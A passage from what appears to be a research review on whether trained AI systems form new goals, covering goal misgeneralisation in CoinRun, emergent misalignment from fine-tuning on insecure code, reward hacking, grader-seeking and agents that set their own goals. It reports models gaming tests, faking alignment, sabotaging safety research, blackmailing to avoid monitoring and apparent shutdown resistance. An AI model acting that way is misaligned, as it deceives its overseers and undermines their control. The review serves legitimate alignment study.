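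In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) instead went back to the original training text. They looked for phrases that often appeared in a trained model's failed attempts. The small model OLMo2, for example, was right only about 6% of the time when it wrote "Let's recheck". They found passages containing these phrases in the text collections used to train OLMo2, trained the base model on them, and repeated the reinforcement learning. In 10 of 11 comparisons, this worked better than training on the same amount of other text from those collections. The gains were at most about two points, and most comparisons used a single run.

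Phrases such as "let's recheck" were common in OLMo2's training text, but Wang and Chen conclude that the model had not learned what to do after writing them. A fixed dataset can therefore contain material that the base model has not learned to use, so the model's failure doesn't show that the material was missing.

### Sharpening in the latest studies

The newest results still mostly find sharpening in mathematics. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that base models match or overtake ordinarily trained ones by k = 256, and proposes a change to training meant to prevent this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states without qualification that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do. It reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is weak support for such a general claim, since it would be a single problem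 on a 30-problem test.

Other results don't fit the pattern so well. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning builds real ability in a 7-billion-parameter model but mainly helps a 32-billion-parameter model find its solutions more efficiently. The evidence, a shrinking lead over supervised training, is rather indirect. In *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a study of models that rate image quality, the trained models did better than their base models at every number of samples. Averaging several of a base model's ratings often closed the gap for unfamiliar kinds of images, but not for images like those in training.

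Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which of a trained model's choices produced its gain. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models preferred different ones. These replacements occurred at only about 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin its answers with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%.

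The base model evidently had most of what it needed, but the choices it still had to learn were hard to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work. When the researchers made the base model write "Wait" by a fixed rule, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. Training had apparently taught the model when checking was worthwhile, which is useful even if the base model could already check its work.

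This experiment also shows that the trained model's pass@k can understate what it has learned. At k = 256, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, which looks like sharpening. But a combination of the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model alone, though its lead over the base model was less certain. The trained model had learned choices that could help solve more problems, but its answers had become too similar for it to benefit fully.

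### Open problems in mathematics

Most of these experiments use models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and problems with known answers. Two recent results involve much more capable systems and problems that nobody had solved. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 68 open mathematical problems with a fixed budget, and the model solved two. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by another, unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors.

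A correct solution to an open problem is strong evidence that a language model can go beyond the solutions in its training text, though someone must also check that the answer was not already in the literature. Two successes in 68 are enough to establish this, though they also show that success was rare under that budget. The manuscripts could provide much more evidence, but their number matters less than how many are both correct and new, and a proof checker can only verify that they are correct.

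Neither result by itself shows that the proofs required reinforcement learning. The base model might have found the same proofs with far more attempts, and examining the proofs can't rule that out. For an open problem, though, this may not matter much in practice. If the base model would need a billion attempts and the trained model needs a hundred, only the trained model is likely to solve the problem.

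### A new solution without a new goal

The measure of success in all these experiments is closed, because an answer key or a proof checker decides what counts as right and nothing the model learns can change it. Schaul points out that an agent can correct its behaviour in response to feedback, but the feedback cannot correct itself. He proposes having an agent play many narrow language games, each with its own reliable score, while a critic decides which games are worth playing. This would give the agent more varied tasks, but something would still have to supply the critic's standard.

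A model that proves a new theorem has therefore found a new solution to a task that people set. It may have formed instrumental goals, such as proving a useful lemma first, but pass@k would not reveal them because it counts only correct answers. Even clear evidence of expansion would not show whether the model had acquired a new final goal.

Evidence of sharpening also wouldn't show that a model's goals are old. A base model has learned from the writing of people with very different aims, and it can imitate nearly any of them. Suppose it tries to flatter the reader in one response out of a thousand, and reinforcement learning makes it do so in almost every response. Measured by pass@k, the model would have gained nothing new, since a thousand samples from the base model would probably include some flattery. But one flattering response in a thousand doesn't amount to a goal. If the trained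 model sought approval in many different situations and changed its methods to get it, it would have a goal that the base model lacked, even though the base model could already produce every sentence the trained model wrote.

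## Unintended goals from a fixed objective

The flattering model would have learned to seek approval because its reward favoured flattery. A system can also score well throughout training and then turn out to pursue something that nobody intended to reward. The Picbreeder comparison showed that, contrary to premise 2, the family, the data and the score do not determine a network's internal organisation. They do not always determine which goal it acquires, either.

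### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. A program generated the levels, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorising a series of moves.

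Once the agents could reliably reach the coin, the researchers moved it to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it in passing. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment, in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

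During training, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end always happened together, so training rewarded both goals equally. Which goal the system learned depended on its inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training procedure to produce one solution when several fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to favour whichever goal is easier to learn, and running right was apparently easier than looking for a coin.

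When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. Suppose that agents always survive, and that one that simply runs right touches a misplaced coin half the time. Its average reward is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9, while an agent that seeks the coin averages 10. The difference is only 1%, but the two goals no longer earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that even agents trained with coins placed only within the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere.

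Other games gave similar results. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. A little variation in the cheese's position during training wasn't enough to stop the mouse from using the corner as a guide; the position had to vary over quite a large region. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, although its training hadn't indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

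In a third game, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting as many as possible was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had been a means to the reward, but it had apparently become something like a goal in itself, as sex did in human evolution.

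Premise 2 therefore needs the same kind of revision as it did for the skull networks, this time adding inductive biases to the list. But CoinRun's designers did not choose a bias towards running right, and they had to move the coin to discover it.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Narrow training can produce much broader unintended behaviour in language models. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including calls for AI to enslave humans. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

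They also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. The second control suggests that insecure code alone was not enough, and that it mattered whether the answer looked like an attempt to harm the person asking.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that bad advice had the same effect as bad code. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Some misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice in the training data was bad, while code required 75%. Training the misaligned model on secure code for only 35 steps removed almost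 all of the misaligned answers.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of four open-weight models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Using another language model as the judge, they found that between 17% and 35% of the answers were coherent and misaligned. When they instead fine-tuned the models on good answers about the same subjects, the rate was never above 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

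### Characters from the training text

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal activity, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates this activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable kind of content. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 that had strengthened most in the misaligned models and raised each one in the original model. The feature most effective at causing misalignment responded mainly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Raising this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several other effective features responded to sarcasm.

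Wang and colleagues propose that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. If a malicious character is likely to write insecure code, then strengthening that character makes the fine-tuning answers more probable and lowers the loss, but the character also behaves maliciously in other situations.

A made-up calculation shows how a few examples could have this effect. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that its answers come from a malicious character rather than a careful one. The malicious character writes insecure code half the time, and the careful one does so 1% of the time. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds by 50, so three of them raise the odds to about 125 to 1 in favour of the malicious character.

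Gradient descent doesn't literally perform this calculation. The calculation also leaves out a third possibility, that the programmer means well but is bad at security, which would explain the code just as well. The fine-tuning data fit both explanations, much as the CoinRun levels fit both "get the coin" and "run right", and the outcome depends on what the model learned earlier.

Reinforcement learning provides further evidence that the malicious character was already in the model. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers without showing it any examples, and it too became misaligned. In its reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a number, so it conveys much less about how a malicious character behaves than thousands of written answers would.

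Vetter and colleagues repeated the search for features in their four models. Raising a single feature in one model produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than fine-tuning had. They then ran a million web pages through the models to see which activated the harmful features most. Many of the top pages were about villains, domination and manipulation, including fan pages about fictional characters.

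But fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably make the models misaligned, and mostly made their answers incoherent. When a language model rewrote the pages as questions and answers, fine-tuning one of the models on them produced misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. This fits their results, but they didn't have the models' training data, and a page activating a feature doesn't show that the model learned the feature from similar pages.

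The method is also biased towards finding that the concepts were old. Vetter and colleagues note that it can only identify existing features that became stronger or weaker, so it would miss a feature that formed during fine-tuning. The experiments that raised and lowered features are good evidence that old concepts play a large part in emergent misalignment, but they can't rule out that new ones do too.

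### Changing what models read about AI

Changing the original training text is a more direct way to test where a disposition comes from. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

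They then gave each model situations in which an AI assistant had to choose between a good action and a bad one, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote none for the second set. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any further training.

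| Text about AI | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second set is better evidence, because the models could not have learned the answers from documents about the same situations. On those questions, text about well-behaved AI still had a large effect, while extra text about badly behaved AI had none. A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so the 51% doesn't indicate a leaning towards bad behaviour. The experiment shows that text about AI can affect a model's choices, but it is much stronger evidence that good examples help than that bad ones do harm.

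The effect also survived some further training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models to follow instructions, gave them some safety training, and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action in 9% of the first set, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI now also chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and choosing between two written options is very different from what an AI system might do when it can act for itself.

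A model's dispositions may also depend on what it has read about the people it deals with, as well as about AI. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that documents about antisocial users of AI affected how a model trusted and cooperated with others. Fine-tuning the same model on some of Tice and colleagues' documents about badly behaved AI did not reproduce these effects.

### Two motives for the same choices

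In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) created a close equivalent of CoinRun for language models. A model had to choose one of five ships for a trading run. It first read synthetic documents in which dispatchers either followed a charter of seven rules or maximised profit. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of correct choices. In the ambiguous version, the charter and the profit motive always favoured the same ship, so the examples fitted both. In the other version, 164 of the examples (2%) went against the motive in the documents. The researchers then tested the model on cases where the two motives favoured different ships.

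| Motive in the documents | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that followed the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favoured profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favoured the charter | 46% |

The documents therefore determined which motive the model acquired only as long as the examples fitted both. Baines and colleagues see this sensitivity to a few examples as a weakness, because developers hope to instil good motives with such documents. The CoinRun results make the sensitivity less surprising. Once the exceptions were in the data, one motive fitted all 8,192 examples and the other failed to fit 164, so the two no longer had the same loss.

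Asking the models about their motives would not have revealed the change. The two models that had read about the charter endorsed it about equally in conversation, but one followed it in 90% of the test cases and the other in 13%. The training method also mattered. Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a different model on ambiguous cases without letting it reason first, and it came to favour profit slightly whatever documents it had read. A version that could reason sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper ship.

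### Learning to cheat

In the experiments described so far, people chose the harmful answers or the conflicting motives. A model can also discover misbehaviour on its own if its scoring method has a loophole. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model might make a program's tests pass without solving the problem the tests were written for.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could lead to broader misbehaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with known loopholes, and gave the models hints about how to exploit them. The models also pretended to share their trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy they tested was to tell the models during training that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable. The models still cheated, but the cheating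 no longer led to broader misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced both results with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by making the program stop before the tests ran, or by writing the expected answers into the program. After training, they measured misbehaviour in other settings, such as blackmailing someone to avoid monitoring or framing a colleague for breaking the law. In five runs, models that had learned to cheat had average scores between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Models with permission to cheat scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

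This result helps explain where the wider misbehaviour comes from. The models learned to exploit the same loopholes for the same reward with and without permission, but they behaved differently elsewhere. As with the educational code, the effect seems to depend on what the behaviour implies about the character of someone who would do it. Jose and Stastny also tried to convey the permission in advance, with about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find bugs. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But its scores were worse after it learned to cheat, between 0.37 and 0.55.

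Results vary between studies. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, but it did not show broad misalignment. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which permission to cheat had no measurable benefit.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model that Anthropic deliberately trained on tasks with loopholes. The model would do serious harm in simulations to get a high score, but it seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the main goal of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked.

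### When behaviour is evidence of a goal

The CoinRun agent may not have a goal in this report's sense, because it may not represent anything that it aims at, even though all these cases are easy to describe in terms of goals. When Langosco and colleagues put it in levels where it could walk through the wall at the end, it kept going right all 114 times it got there. It was evidently not aiming for the wall or for the place where the coin used to be. It may have had no destination, only a skilful habit of moving right. The mouse in the maze has a better claim to having a goal, since it had to find a different route through each maze to reach the same corner.

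Langosco and colleagues also use a formal test, which compares two explanations of an agent's path. On one, the agent is trying to reach some goal, and on the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule:

P(path if it has a goal) = Σ P(path given the goal) × P(goal)

P(path if it is a device) = Σ P(path given the rule) × P(rule)

Each sum covers all the goals or rules under consideration, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand. In a small grid world, one program kept going to where its target used to be, and the test gave a 0.9999 probability that it had a goal. Another program had memorised a single route, like the rat that can only repeat its turns, and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The test gave it a 0.07 probability of having a goal.

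The test is impractical outside very small worlds because there are too many possible goals and rules to add up. It also measures only behaviour, so a system could pass without representing anything if its rule were complicated enough to produce the right path from every starting point and was missing from the list of rules.

Language models raise a further difficulty because they have learned to write like people who have goals. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much research on misaligned language models claims more than its evidence supports. A model that seems to pursue a goal may be playing a role, misreading ambiguous instructions, or following a simple rule such as "finish the task". In one case they cite, models appeared to resist being shut down out of self-preservation, but a later investigation traced much of this behavior to unclear instructions and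 a push to complete the task.

The measurements can also be unreliable. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers with different judging models and cut-off points, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but unusual artistic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. The rates of 17% to 35% in Vetter and colleagues' models are well above these figures, so scoring problems probably don't explain them. But those rates come from separate answers to single questions, and any of those answers could still be role-play.

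A better test is to change what a model believes and see whether its actions change accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this to find out whether models try to please their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents. According to one set, the grader rewards a certain style of code and the developers prefer another. The second set reverses these preferences. The researchers then measured

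grader gap = how often the first copy uses the grader's preferred style − how often the second copy uses that same style.

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 points, which suggests that the model is following the grader. If both use it 80% of the time, the gap is zero, and the model probably uses that style regardless of the grader. The comparison also helps rule out that the model uses a style only because the documents mention it a lot.

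The gap was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tasks, compared with 33 in the original. Højmark and colleagues also tested several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow during the run, while the model's response to other authorities changed much less. At the late stage, the model's honesty in two tests also depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

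This evidence comes closer than any other in this section to showing a goal in the required sense. The late model seems to represent what the grader rewards and to use it as a standard in tasks as different as choosing a coding style and keeping a promise. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, since a model that didn't follow the grader might simply not have absorbed the documents. Jose and Stastny's model expressed the belief described in its documents, but the belief did not have the expected effect on its later training.

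### New to the designers, familiar from the data

The designers did not intend to produce a mouse that prefers a corner to cheese or a model that tries to please its grader, so these goals, if they are goals, were new to them. But the concepts involved all came from material in the training data. Every training maze had a top right corner, and going there always led to reward. The language models' training text included descriptions of villains, and the models that learned to satisfy a grader had been trained extensively on scored tasks.

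The mouse's network began with random weights, so it had no concepts, and training had to form any that it came to use. In terms of the second question about new goals, the mouse's goal needed a concept that the network did not have at the start. The misaligned language models apparently needed no new concept, because the malicious character was already in them and fine-tuning only made it more prominent.

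The original argument holds that a trained system's goals must already be present in what its designers gave it. This is plausible if it means that the data must contain the materials for a goal, but false if it means that someone must have supplied the goal itself, since a corner becomes a goal only when something tries to reach it. None of these experiments tested whether training can produce a goal for which the data held no materials, such as a preference for heavy objects in a learner that had never lifted anything.

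Even the plausible version has limited use for prediction. In CoinRun, the designers could have listed the few things that always went together with the coin and checked each one. Nobody could make such a list for a model trained on much of the web, because that text includes almost anything people have ever wanted.

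## Agents that choose their own goals

Some agents propose their own goals, unlike the mouse that kept running to the corner of its maze, which never picked that corner from a set of options. These agents are the most direct test of premise 3, which holds that a goal requires a representation of what the system aims at. If the premise is right, an agent can propose only goals that its concepts allow it to represent. How much this limits the agent depends on which concepts it has and how it can combine them.

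### How an autotelic agent works

An autotelic agent sets and pursues its own goals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward R(*h*) depends only on *h*, the history of what has happened so far. An autotelic agent's reward R(*h*, *g*) also depends on its current goal *g*, so the same events can count as success for one goal and failure for another. The agent picks a goal from those it can represent, tries to achieve it, judges for itself whether it has succeeded, learns from the result and picks again.

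The agent also needs a way to choose among goals, and a common method is to favour those on which it is improving. Suppose a robot has three goals. It picks up a cup 95% of the time, the same as last week. It stacks two cups 45% of the time, up from 20% last week. It has never balanced a cup on a pencil. Stacking is the only goal on which it has improved, so it practises stacking and spends little time on what it has already mastered or can't yet do.

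The robot chose to stack cups because its designers had made improvement the criterion for choosing goals. Its goals can change every day, but that criterion stays fixed.

### When goal-setting counts as open-ended

In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) define open-endedness for a process that produces "tokens", which can be anything, including goals. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for every time *t*, there is a later time *t*′ at which the process produces a token that is new to that observer. A learning problem is open-ended if its goals come from such a process. Unlike the definition from Hughes and colleagues, theirs doesn't require the observer to learn anything from the tokens.

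An open-ended process never stops producing new goals, so it must produce infinitely many. XLand's composed goals do not meet this requirement because their number, though enormous, is finite. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set may be as good as an open-ended one for an agent with a finite life.

An agent can easily generate infinitely many goals, for example by aiming to travel at 9 km/h, then 9.9, then 9.99 and so on. To exclude such cases, Sigaud and colleagues suggest a more demanding observer, or a process that keeps producing new *spaces* of goals as well as new goals. For the toy learner, "reach the red round thing" belongs to the space it already has, but "reach the heaviest thing" needs a new space. Sigaud and colleagues accept that a process could also produce an endless series of trivial spaces.

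It is hard to tell in practice whether an agent meets the definition. Sigaud and colleagues propose counting its new goals over time and extrapolating the curve, but a finite record can be misleading. If a process had 100 million possible goals and produced a new one every minute, the count would rise steadily for 190 years and then stop rising. They also describe a more practical test, in which researchers leave an agent alone for a long time without tasks and then give it tasks it could not have prepared for. This test measures what the agent has learned, but not whether it would keep finding new goals.

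### New goals from familiar words

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes IMAGINE, an early agent that makes up goals it has never encountered. IMAGINE controls a hand in a two-dimensional simulated world. Each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types, such as dogs, cactuses and sofas. The hand can move, grasp objects, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them food or water.

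A second program acts as a parent, describing what the agent has achieved after each attempt in sentences such as "grasp red cat". The agent adds each new sentence to its list of possible goals. It also trains a neural network to predict whether a sentence is true of a scene. In training, sentences on the list that the parent left out of its description count as false. This network then supplies the agent's reward.

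The agent makes up further goals by swapping words. If it has heard both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". It picks imagined goals half the time and goals it has heard the other half.

Colas and colleagues set aside some achievable goals for testing, and the parent never describes these to the agent. The agent has to judge its own success at them from what the same words meant in other sentences. To make this easier, they designed the network to process each object separately in the same way, so that what it learns about growing one object can carry over to another. They report that imagining goals improved both exploration and the agent's ability to follow unfamiliar descriptions.

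Swapping words doesn't always produce a sensible goal. Grasping a tree is much like grasping a lion, but animals grow when they receive food or water, while plants grow only when they receive water. An agent that has grown only animals might reasonably bring food to a tree, and would learn only by trying that this doesn't work. "Grow red lamp" is grammatical but impossible. An agent that tries it still raises its score on one of the researchers' measures of exploration, which counts bringing food or water to objects that can't grow. This is a fair measure of how much the agent tries out, but it favours agents that imagine impossible goals.

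IMAGINE's goals are new combinations of old concepts. The researchers chose test sentences whose words all appeared in the training sentences, so they never tested whether the agent could acquire a concept it had no word for. The parent program also helped the agent by setting out the objects needed for whatever goal it had announced and by supplying all the words through its descriptions. Sigaud and colleagues would call such an agent teachable, because others influence which goals it generates. IMAGINE picks one of its goals at random for each attempt, which gives little reason to think that it values any of them.

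### Unlimited goals from a fixed grammar

IMAGINE would eventually run out of goals, because swapping one word for another never makes a sentence longer. A vocabulary of 50 words allows fewer than 6.4 million strings of up to four words, most of them nonsense. The grammar that Colas and colleagues used describes 256 achievable goals.

One extra rule would remove the limit by letting a goal be either a basic goal or a basic goal followed by "then" and another goal. The rule applies to its own results, so "grasp red cat, then go bottom left, then grow green tree" is also a goal. With 256 basic goals, there are 65,536 two-step goals, about 16.8 million three-step goals, and no limit on the number of steps. An observer who counts every new sequence as a new goal would have to call this open-ended.

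But no sequence on this endless list mentions weight, just as an endless list of even numbers never includes 3. A fixed grammar can therefore give an agent unlimited goals and still leave some goals inexpressible.

### The games people invent

Children's goals are often too complicated to describe in a sentence about one object. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual definition of a goal as maximising future reward is inadequate for agents that set their own tasks. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, instead represent a goal as a short program that scores a record of what someone did.

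The researchers showed people a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a game for one player. They collected 98 games and translated them by hand into a small programming language. The program for throwing balls into a bin, for instance, adds a point each time the player holds a ball, the ball is then in motion, and it ends up in the bin. Programs can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends.

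People often reused the same few structures. The five most common accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences, though half of the 126 structures appeared only once. The games also reflected common sense about objects, in that many involved throwing balls or stacking blocks but nobody proposed stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a program that invents games. It scores each candidate game *g* by

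f(*g*) = θ · φ(*g*),

where φ(*g*) is a list of 89 features, such as the size of the program and whether any of its conditions are redundant, and θ is a list of weights. They fitted the weights so that the 98 human games scored higher than versions with randomly altered parts. An evolutionary search sorts candidate games into niches, meaning broad types of game. It takes a game, alters it or crosses it with another, and keeps the result if it fills an empty niche or beats the game already there.

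Of the 2,000 generated games, 1,889 scored higher than the lowest-scoring human game, and half scored above the human median. The researchers fitted the score to favour human games, so these figures mainly show that the search works. Ratings by people are better evidence. When a generated game shared a niche with a human game, raters judged it much as they judged the human games. They gave lower ratings on average to generated games in niches with no human game. Some of these combined sensible parts that didn't belong together, such as throwing golf balls and arranging blocks.

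The search can therefore produce convincing variations on the kinds of games people invent, but it does less well with games that are less like the 98 examples guiding it. All of its games combine concepts that the researchers put into the language. The search also doesn't play the games, so it produces descriptions of goals without pursuing them.

The games people invented are also new combinations, and nothing about them suggests that their inventors first had to acquire a new concept. The researchers could express the main content of all 98 games in one small language, using concepts such as "holding", "in", "on" and "near". This is not surprising, since they designed the language for these games, and translating the games by hand may have lost something.

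### Language models without a task

A language model starts with a far larger vocabulary than IMAGINE. It can write "find the heaviest object" without help, so the goals it picks are more informative than the goals it can express.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each. The system prompt told them, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's final response in each cycle became a note to itself in the next. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

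| Pattern | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a project | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Experimenting on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

In one project, o3 read about how ants find food and proposed a search algorithm with "negative pheromones" that mark bad routes. It then wrote code for the algorithm and, unable to run it, found four bugs by reasoning through it. In one of the self-experiments, Gemini incorrectly predicted its own first action in the next cycle.

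Models clearly differ in what they do when free to choose, but the consistency of GPT-5, o3 and Opus across runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because Szeider ran every model at a temperature of 0.2 or less. At that setting, a model picks the most likely next token nearly every time, so three runs from the same prompt would tend to be similar anyway. However, Grok did something different in each of its three runs, even at a temperature of zero.

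The models were also given some direction, despite having "no external task." The same prompt described them as designed for "continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore. When Gemini asked the operator about its purpose, the operator replied that Gemini was there to explore whatever interested it. Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human-written text. The models showed no sign of a drive to survive, since none asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session ended, but ten cycles is a short test.

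Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, explicitly instructed a small model, Qwen3-4B, to propose its own tasks. The model could read and write files, including a long-term memory. When it chose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a palindrome checker, all common exercises in its training data. It sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task and then proposed the same one again. When the prompt encouraged it to explore its files, it often got stuck rereading the same ones.

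Nachkov and colleagues concede that an agent's goals are always limited by how its designers built and prompted it, even if the prompt only tells it to be creative. They are interested in agents whose behaviour nevertheless *appears* unbounded. They are right about the limit, but a person's brain and upbringing also limit what the person can want, so this doesn't distinguish machines from people. A more serious problem is that the agent could have described countless other programs but kept proposing the ones it had seen most often, such as the leap-year checker. The study was informal and tested one small model, which the researchers suspect had never been trained to propose tasks.

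### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested much more capable models in a world created after those models were trained. They built a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and gave a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7 control of a body that could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. They ran thirteen copies, all called Eko, for thirty hours each. Every hour, they reset the island and cleared the model's context, so an agent kept only what it had written in its files.

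Nobody gave the agents a task. Each session opened with the word "Begin", and whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted.

The agents built towers, climbed hills and invented games. One used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up cubes as bowling pins. Another placed eight cubes around a monument and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. A third drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes each time to choose a shape it hadn't drawn. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) say in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* that current agents cannot maintain and pursue goals by themselves over extended interactions. The agent that drew the figures is at least a modest counterexample, though it depended on its notes and on the automatic messages.

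Cloos and colleagues then ran a test much like the one Sigaud and colleagues describe. They gave each experienced agent four one-hour tasks that it had not prepared for, and compared it with a copy with blank memory files.

| Task | After 30 hours | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 agents | 2 of 13 agents |
| Objects placed on the highest point, the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
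| Failed to throw a block onto the Spire from below | 3 of 13 agents | more than half |
| Tallest tower | similar | similar |

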